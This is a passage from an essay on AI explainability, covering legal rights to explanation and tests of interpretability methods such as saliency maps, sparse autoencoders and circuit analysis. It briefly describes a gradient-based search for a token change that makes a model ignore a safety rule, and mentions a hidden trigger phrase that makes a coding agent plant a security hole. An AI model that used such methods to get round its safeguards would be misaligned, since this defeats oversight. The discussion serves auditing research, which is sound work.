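Ananny and Crawford turn to research on education for an alternative to inspection. Friedrich Froebel, who invented the kindergarten, gave children physical objects to combine so they could learn how patterns arise from simple parts. Seymour Papert designed the programming language LOGO so that children could build models of complex systems and see how the models behaved. Mitchel Resnick and colleagues later made computational construction kits that deliberately hide some mechanisms and let children manipulate others. In this tradition, changing a few well-chosen parts of a system may teach a learner more than seeing all of it.

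W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), generalised the idea in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described an engineer who receives a sealed box with input and output terminals, applies whatever voltages or shocks they choose to the inputs, watches the outputs, and tries to deduce what the box contains. Ashby thought people spend much of their lives in this position. A child learns to open a door by moving the handle and watching the latch, without seeing what connects them.

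Suppose the parity box takes its bits one at a time, and its lamp always shows the parity so far. An observer sends a 1 and the lamp comes on, then sends another 1 and it goes off. The same input has had opposite effects, so the input alone can't determine the output. Ashby's remedy is to take the box's history into account. Once the observer notes whether the lamp was already on, there are four cases to try. A 0 leaves the lamp as it was, and a 1 switches it. The observer has discovered, without opening the box, that it has a memory, although four trials can't rule out other behaviour, such as a different response to the thousandth bit.

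Ashby acknowledged that this method has a limit. A wheel that turns against a spring in a trough of oil can obey the same equation as an electrical circuit with suitable components. If covers hide everything except the dials, an observer cannot find out which box is which by experimenting on the inputs. The observer can control the dials without knowing this, but needs to know it to predict what will happen when the oil leaks out.

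### Does seeing the workings help people catch mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw these weights. Others had a black box and saw only the features that went in and the price that came out.

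The researchers also varied whether the model used eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. They adjusted the two versions to give the same price for nearly every flat in the study, so that differences in people's answers would come from how the model looked rather than what it advised. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. The rest guessed what the model would say, saw its answer, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its answers. But on ordinary flats, they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did, even though everyone would have done better by copying the model.

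The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, it valued this flat at $1.5 million, $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did, although the researchers had expected them to notice the mistake more often. Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model valued the flat at $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

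The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted earlier participants from the strange layout. Participants shown a black-box model had also wrongly assumed that it would allow for the layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price. The researchers thought this guess might also have lowered those participants' own estimates.

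In the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, some of the 800 participants saw a message in red when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the model's workings were again worse at correcting it. With the message, they did about as well as people with a black box. This supports the explanation that the extra detail drew attention away from the flat.

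The warning removed the harm, but seeing the model's workings still brought no advantage. Participants who saw them were better at predicting the model's output, which is one standard of understanding, but they were no better at recognising when it was wrong, and sometimes worse. The information they needed was on the screen. Anyone who thought about the $350,000 per bathroom could have worked out which flats the model would overprice.

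The participants were laypeople paid between $1 and $2.50 for a short task with a very simple model, so the result is weak evidence about specialists who spend months on a neural network. It is better evidence about what happens when a company shows users a model's workings without further help. The experiment also didn't test learning by interaction, because participants couldn't remove a bathroom and watch the predicted price change. Interaction may mislead people too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to use a system when they could adjust it, even if the adjustments did nothing.

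Later work also gives little reason to expect explanations alone to help much. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference.

### A loan refusal in numbers

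A person who has just been refused a loan may want to know what would have had to be different for her to get it, rather than how the whole model works. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose giving her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to her details that would have led to a different decision. Each explanation covers a single case, and producing it requires only the ability to run the model on altered applications.

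Suppose a bank gives an applicant two points for every £1,000 of income and four for every year at her current address. It takes away three points for every £1,000 of debt, and another 12 if her postcode is on a certain list. It lends to people with at least 60 points. She earns £30,000, owes £8,000, has lived at her address for six years, and has a postcode on the list. Her score is

60 + 24 − 24 − 12 = 48,

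so she is 12 points short. There are several ways in which she could have gained them.

| Change | Points gained | Typical variation among applicants | Size of change ÷ typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £36,000 instead of £30,000 | 12 | £12,000 | 0.5 |
| Debt of £4,000 instead of £8,000 | 12 | £5,000 | 0.8 |
| Nine years at the address instead of six | 12 | 4 years | 0.75 |

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell look for the altered application x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

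λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score needed. The distance d(x, x′) adds up the changes after dividing each by how much that fact typically varies, as in the last column of the table. The search increases the weight λ until the altered application scores close enough to y′. Among the solutions that change income, debt or time at the address, the income change is the nearest, with a distance of 0.5, so the bank would tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been £36,000.

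Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change. One explanation may not serve all three purposes. Suppose a loan applicant has already repaid half her debt, but the bank's record is out of date. Correcting the record would get her the loan, but an explanation that mentions only her income gives her no reason to check it. For this kind of reason, Wachter and her colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

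A more serious objection is that a counterfactual can be true and still conceal what matters. In this example, the woman would have scored 60 and got the loan on the same income if her postcode weren't on the list. The statement about income is still correct, but it makes the refusal look like an ordinary judgement about money. A bank that is allowed to choose which counterfactual to give can nearly always find one that looks harmless.

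Letting the applicant choose the question solves part of the problem. She could ask what would have happened to an identical application from another postcode, and the answer would expose the deduction. But the answer wouldn't be good advice, because if she moved, she would gain 12 points for the postcode and lose 24 for her time at the address, leaving her with 36. Also, if the model inferred her district from something less obvious, such as where she shops, she might never think to ask about it. Someone who could inspect the model would have a better chance of finding out which question to ask.

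### What European law requires

An Austrian case shows how courts deal with these problems. A mobile phone company refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm hadn't provided it. The firm had told CK that it gave certain facts about her equal weight, and the information it sent showed her to have very good credit, even though she had been refused the contract.

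The Vienna court that had to enforce this ruling appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert said the firm should also list the scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the law requires.

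The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK, who had been given a credit score, may demand a concise and accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because a person can't readily understand either. The complexity of a firm's system doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it. For a credit score like CK's, the national court could find it enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

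The judges also held that a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

Under the ruling, a complete description of a system doesn't count as an explanation of a decision, for much the same reason that a copy of a network's weights doesn't explain its behaviour to most people. But the phrase "actually applied" means that the explanation must also have something like faithfulness. CK had been told that her credit was very good, yet a phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month. Anyone could see the mismatch without inspecting the scoring system, but somebody had to examine what the scoring firm had done to find out which account was true.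 The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain how it arrived at the actual result.

A firm that wrote its own scoring rule can easily satisfy both of these parts of the ruling. With a neural network, a firm may satisfy only one, because correctly stating what result different data would have produced doesn't reveal the procedure. The judgment doesn't settle what "principles" a firm should describe if it trained a network and can't state any.

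Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A person can request this from an organisation that used the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that an official or bank employee makes with an AI system's advice. Because the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure, Article 86 comes closer to Ananny and Crawford's proposal than a rule about algorithms alone would.

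Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But it is unclear how much force the right has now. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left that article's date alone but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. As of December 2026, the right formally applies to a category whose defining rules don't apply yet.

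Under the amended Act, a system already in use before the December 2027 date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that does not significantly change an older scoring model might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies had published one of these by then.

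### Contesting a decision without understanding it

People successfully contest decisions that nobody has explained to them. A driver can get a parking fine cancelled with a photograph showing the car was somewhere else, without learning why the camera misread the number plate. The loan applicant can also prove she has repaid her debt, or ask a member of staff to review her case. If she succeeds, she gets what she wanted, though the model may be as hard to understand as before. Contestability is therefore valuable for its own sake, but a successful challenge does not prove that anyone understands the system.

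The Court of Justice nevertheless links the two, reasoning that the right to contest can't fully protect people who don't know the reasons for a decision. This is true in many cases, because someone who doesn't know which facts affected the decision can't tell which to dispute and may not suspect that anything is wrong. The parking fine is unusual because the driver can see the mistake immediately.

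Challenges can also teach people about a system if somebody collects the results. Suppose applicants contest 120 refusals from one district and staff reverse 90 of them, while they reverse only 30 of 120 from everywhere else. The difference between 75% and 25% is a good reason to investigate how the bank treats that district. These rates don't measure how often the bank makes mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain. A system that affects people who rarely complain would look better than it is. The number of challenges also doesn't measure mistakes in people's favour, since hardly anyone contests a loan they received.

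### What outsiders need to see

Professional auditors might cover what individual challenges miss. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders can't audit a system properly if the company only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Such tests can miss failures and do little to help explain the ones they find. With access to the weights and activations, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study parts of the system separately, and retrain a copy to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show.

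Access to a model's internals can make testing much more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether replacing one token in a 20-token prompt would make a model ignore a safety rule, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Trying every replacement takes about two million runs. With access to the internals, the auditor can calculate the slope of the output with respect to the numbers that represent each token, and use it to estimate the effects of all two million replacements at once. The estimates are rough, so the auditor still has to run the few hundred most promising replacements. If a company permits only ordinary queries, outside auditors can't use this shortcut, but the company's staff and anyone who steals the weights can.

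Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's internal tests. In the example of the bank that changed its limit from 6% to 5%, an auditor could find the cause of the refusals in these records but not in the weights. The proposal combines looking inside a system with much of what Ananny and Crawford mean by looking across it.

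Companies object that such access could leak their secrets or let someone steal a model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors legally bound to confidentiality can work on the company's premises, or send their calculations to the company's computers and receive only the results. The EU court similarly lets an authority examine trade secrets that the affected person may not see.

Access doesn't give auditors the power to change a system. If a company can ignore their report, the audit has the weakness that Ananny and Crawford found in transparency generally, which is that exposing a problem doesn't force anyone to fix it. Only a regulator, a court or customers who can leave will then make the company change. The auditors' findings may also be wrong, even with access. If they conclude that an applicant was refused because of a feature representing the applicant's district, they are relying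 on the methods that identified and named that feature, which are fallible.

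## Do the methods find the truth when the truth is known?

A laboratory developing a blood test first tries it on samples whose contents it already knows. A test that detects 90 of 100 infected samples is useless if it also reports an infection in 90 of 100 healthy ones. Methods for inspecting AI models need similar trials on models whose workings are already known, because nobody can look up the right answer for a commercial model. If a method wrongly labels a feature "the applicant's district", there may be no sign of the mistake.

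Researchers can test a method against a known answer in two ways. They can apply it to a system that somebody designed and see whether it recovers the design. They can also replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever the network learned, and see whether the method still appears to find something.

### Neuroscience on a microchip

Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to fix a radio. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of a real processor, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had stripped the chip with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds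 each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as an animal's behaviours.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how close the usual analyses of brain data would come to this description.

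The first analysis took an algorithm that groups cells by their connections and applied it to the chip's wiring. It found several types of transistor around three of the registers. One group held stored values, and two others mostly turned ones into zeros and zeros into ones. These groups correspond to something real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of groups doesn't reveal the cycle of reading, decoding and executing instructions.

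Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 belong to parts with simple jobs, such as adding, which the games use in different ways while starting up. A fourth game might well need the same transistors, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do.

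Neuroscientists also study how a neuron's firing rate varies with a property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but none of the five in their published examples has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The match most likely arose because the picture and the chip's activity both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

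The other analyses had similar problems:

| Analysis | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs are almost independent, but larger groups act together, as in brains | Very simple connections produce this pattern, which doesn't identify any function |
| Average activity in regions of the chip | Each region has its own rhythm | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
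| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Two parts of the decoder communicate in Donkey Kong, and the accumulator (a store for results) doesn't affect the registers in Pitfall | The two parts work independently, and the accumulator does affect the registers |
| Summarising all the transistors with six signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock, and one follows its switching between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but knowing about them explains little of how the chip processes information |

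The third analysis also got some things right, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator. Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods revealed structure in the processor but didn't satisfactorily explain it, and that more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

### Objections to the chip experiment

The games were a poor choice for studying the chip, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. They simulated only the start of each game, with nobody at the joystick, and even that uses many parts of the chip at once. The removals would have been easier to interpret if the processor had repeated a single calculation. Suppose one program only adds numbers and another only copies them. If removing a transistor stops the first program but not the second, that transistor is probably part of the adder.

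They also admit that better theories would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. And they set a high standard, which is what an engineering student knows about processors. Finding the clock signal falls well short of that, but it is still a partial success.

Researchers who study neural networks can avoid some of these problems. The team that traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its own inputs and tested a specific hypothesis about separate paths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the statistics behind such research, agrees with Nanda that full access to a network gives researchers an advantage over scientists in other fields.

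Access to a system's internals isn't enough to understand it, though. Jonas and Kording could also read and change every transistor in their simulation at any moment, but they lacked a good idea of what to look for and tasks that isolated one function. Interpretability researchers can usually design such tasks for arithmetic, but it is much less obvious how to design them for deception.

### Saliency maps and random weights

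Researchers tried random weights in image classifiers before trying them in language models. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. The maps often look convincing, with a bright outline of the bird when the classifier reported one.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew its saliency maps after each layer. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, drew the same maps however much of the classifier was random, so their maps didn't show what the classifier had learned. The plain gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each pixel) and GradCAM (which uses slopes from a late layer) passed the test because their maps changed.

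A map can look right without depending much on the weights. For example, a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels has the gradient (w₁, w₂), which changes completely if the weights do. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the first pixel is black background (0) and the second is part of a white digit (1), the map is (0, w₂). The background stays dark and the digit stands out for almost any weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of this kind still looked right to the eye after the weights had been randomized, even though the pattern of positive and negative values was gone. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

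"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested classifiers trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the classifier had learned something sensible about its shape.

Some methods passed the tests, so the record is more mixed than Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay in AI Frontiers suggests when it uses the Guided Backpropagation result as evidence that interpretability research has failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the outcome of the tests depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. On images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks and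 drew visibly different maps for random ones. This is a good defence of the method on such images, but it doesn't help a doctor looking at an ordinary scan, who can't tell whether a map reflects the network or only the picture.

### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave sparse autoencoders the same kind of test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and of random versions of those models. Another language model then described what each feature responded to. The score measured how well that model could use the description to tell whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

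In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained models, particularly for the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control that represented a word with new random numbers every time it occurred.

That control suggests why the scores are high. In an ordinary random network, the word "Tuesday" starts out as the same list of numbers every time, and random multiplications turn it into another fairly consistent list. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature for that list, and "the word Tuesday" describes it accurately, but the feature doesn't reflect anything the network learned. Consistent with this, the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

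Heap and colleagues' result means that an average score of 0.9 doesn't show that a model's features have anything to do with what the model learned. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they cite a study of chess-playing networks in which sparse autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made part of the autoencoder random and left the language model unchanged, working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on the accuracy of feature descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept such as the sentiment of a review. On editing facts, such as changing the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as its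 language, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 against 0.72.

These figures make the autoencoders look worse than they are. The closest matches came mostly from a version whose feature directions started out random but could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with one that was at right angles to it, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this version could still learn a lot. With fixed random directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and one measure of how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

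Fixed random directions did as well as trained ones at detecting a concept with a single feature; both scored 0.70. An autoencoder with over 70,000 features is likely to have one that matches almost any concept by chance. The fact that a feature predicts sentiment is therefore very weak evidence that it is "the sentiment feature". A successful edit is somewhat better evidence.

### The dead salmon

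In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the results in the standard way. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places in the brain without allowing for chance. If a scan covers 10,000 places and each has a 1% probability of a false alarm, about 100 will seem active even when there is no brain activity.

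*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on AI models has the same weakness, in a form that is harder to fix. According to the paper, saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods based on intervention have produced plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these explanations, but not those that fit a random network far better than chance, as a probe's often does.

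The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and compare it with what the same method finds in random networks. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network and on a number of randomised copies, and then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 9 of 100 random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is 10/101, or about 0.10, which is weak evidence that the method found something that training produced. If none do, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

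In a standard experiment, probes trained on every layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than guessing. But none of them did significantly better than probes trained on 100 random copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

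One objection is that a random network, unlike the dead salmon, passes on much of what is in its input, including words like "awful" and "superb", so a probe that finds sentiment there is detecting something real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this. Its result means that much of BERT's information about parts of speech was already in the representation of each word, not that the other layers contain none. Comparing BERT with the random copies helps to measure what the trained layers add.

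Researchers can choose which parts of a model to randomise to suit their question. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The random copies kept the trained model's starting representation of each word but had random layers. The starting representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The figure for the trained layers was clearly higher at the end, so training had added information about geography beyond what the words supplied.

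Some researchers would rather have better methods than more statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as comparing probes with random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, from the test. For large models, it recommends comparisons that need less compute, such as shuffling the labels. The test seems hard to object to as a minimum, but the paper itself calls it a low bar. An explanation can beat every random copy and still be wrong about the trained network, and several incompatible explanations may pass.

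### Findings that failed on new data

Testing an explanation on data that wasn't used to produce it can also expose mistakes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. From the Quora data alone, a researcher might naturally have concluded that it was a song neuron.

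In sentences from Wikipedia, however, neuron 221 responded most to historical events introduced by a date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In sentences from novels, it responded to people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. The neurons the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the sentences that scored highest on a neuron in BERT, some held those that scored highest on a random direction in its activations, and the rest were drawn by chance. Neither person knew which sets were drawn by chance. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of those drawn by chance. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences was therefore no sign that the neuron was more meaningful than a random direction.

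This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the edge are about different things in different collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a more stable meaning, and they recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

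The feature for adding 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku did better on this kind of check, because replacing it had the expected effect even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Bolukbasi and colleagues only observed neurons, so their result is mainly evidence against explanations based only on examples.

Findings from experiments that intervene on a model's internals can also fail on new data. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. Existing methods worked at this scale and identified a small set of attention heads and neuron blocks. Some of the heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "third item".

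In ordinary multiple-choice questions, the third answer is always labelled C, so an attention head that tracks position and one that tracks the letter C behave alike. The researchers distinguished the two by labelling the answers with random letters. With these labels, their explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite this study and point out that it took months of intensive work. That much work is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain a whole model this way. A company that tested the explanation only on ordinary questions would have believed it was more complete than it was. The failure is less damaging, because the researchers made a claim precise enough to test, tested it and reported that it was incomplete. Barez and colleagues note that researchers in the field have recently called for testable claims like this one, which others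 can refute or reproduce.

### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can now test these methods on transformers whose circuits are known, rather than on a chip from the 1970s. Tracr converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so anyone can compare a proposed circuit with the program. TracrBench is a larger collection of such networks. Their weights are much tidier than those of trained networks, which makes them an easy test. InterpBench supplies more realistic transformers whose circuits are also known.

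According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), researchers have used these collections to check whether a method finds the right parts, but few have tested whether anyone can correctly explain what those parts do. The paper introduces a benchmark, built on InterpBench, in which AI agents have to explain a circuit's components.

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated the activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and configured each autoencoder with both numbers. When all the features were equally common, TopK, a design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. Three more flexible designs reconstructed the activations reasonably well but recovered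 almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3.

In a more realistic version of the experiment, some features were common and others very rare. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so that measure did not reveal the difference. Nearly all the recovered features were common, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour. The phrase that makes the imaginary coding agent plant a security hole is rarer than even the rarest features in the experiment, which occurred about three times in a million inputs.

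Other artificial tests have gone better. In Heap and colleagues' test, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost perfectly, provided it had enough features of its own and a well-chosen penalty. With a real model, though, nobody knows how many features there are, how many should be active at once, or which penalty is right.

### Which methods score best?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on four tasks and five models. In the part on finding circuits, the best methods either estimate each connection's importance from gradients or learn which connections they can switch off without harming the result.

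The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as whether to carry a one in addition. If a researcher copies the right pattern from 27 + 35, which requires a carry, into the model while it works on 21 + 32, the answer should change from 53 to 63. The best method, distributed alignment search, learns which directions make such swaps produce the expected answer. It has the advantage that researchers tell it what to look for, which they can't do when they don't suspect what a model is hiding. Sparse autoencoders lack this advantage, but their features also did no better than plain neurons, which is disappointing because sparse autoencoders were developed to provide better units than neurons.

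*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements from a later competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped find circuits, and more flexible, non-linear methods were much better at locating quantities. The gains from flexible methods call for some caution, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which sufficiently flexible methods seemed to find an algorithm in networks that didn't implement it.

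Another problem is that a circuit's faithfulness score can depend on how it is measured. Researchers usually replace the activity in the rest of the network and compare the output with that of the intact model, and the choice of replacement can change which circuit scores better. In the network that scores film reviews, the output is A − B, where A signals "good" without "not" and B signals both words together. One possible circuit contains only A, and another contains only B. If the missing neuron always takes the value it has for "good", the squared errors over the four possible reviews add up to 1 for the circuit with A and 3 for the one with B. If it always takes the value it has for "not good", the totals are reversed, even though neither neuron has changed and both matter equally in the real network.

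Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this leads to a wrong choice. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size and called one better if it matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts (or, for one task, gave more correct answers). They made some circuits by swapping parts of known ones and took others from four automatic circuit-finding methods.

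On four tasks in trained language models, when the replacement activity came from other prompts, the usual score was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2–24.4% of the pairs from the automatic methods. Replacing the missing activity with zeros could make the score wrong far more often. On a task about comparing years, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher 53.4% of the time. On one InterpBench task, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and in those cases it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit.

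Many of the mistakes were small. When the replacements came from other prompts, the altered circuit that wrongly scored better was usually only a few percentage points worse. Some disagreement is also harmless, since the score compares the probabilities of all possible outputs, and two circuits can differ in these while giving the same answer. A better search wouldn't fix the larger mistakes, because the right circuit would score worse even if the search found it. Geng and colleagues restored some of the signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases. In 96 of them, the better circuit then scored better, which is strong evidence that the replacements had at least partly caused those mistakes. Their own standard is still behavioural, so a circuit could win every comparison and yet work differently from the model.

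## Is there one explanation, and can a person grasp it?

If two circuits can give the same answers by different means, researchers need to know how often several explanations of one network pass the same tests, and whether a person could follow those that pass. Much of the evidence comes from very small networks that do arithmetic or logic, because researchers can run every possible input through them and already know the mathematics of the task.

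### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave probably the most complete account of any trained network up to that time. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17.

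The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

The network placed the numbers on a circle. The 113 points are equally spaced, about 3.19 degrees apart, so 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2 degrees. Adding the angles gives 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. Going past a full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113.

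The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs the school identities for adding angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 70 and 60, the cosine is 0.717 − 0.132 = 0.585, which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees. The output weights hold the cosine and sine of every candidate answer c. A third identity, cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y, combines these with the sum's cosine and sine into a score that is highest when the candidate's angle matches the sum's.

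The network does this on several circles at once. On circle k, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round k times, so the angle of a is 2πka/113. Leaving aside that the circles have slightly different weights, the score for candidate c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, a + b − c = 70 + 60 − 17 = 113, so every term is the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1.

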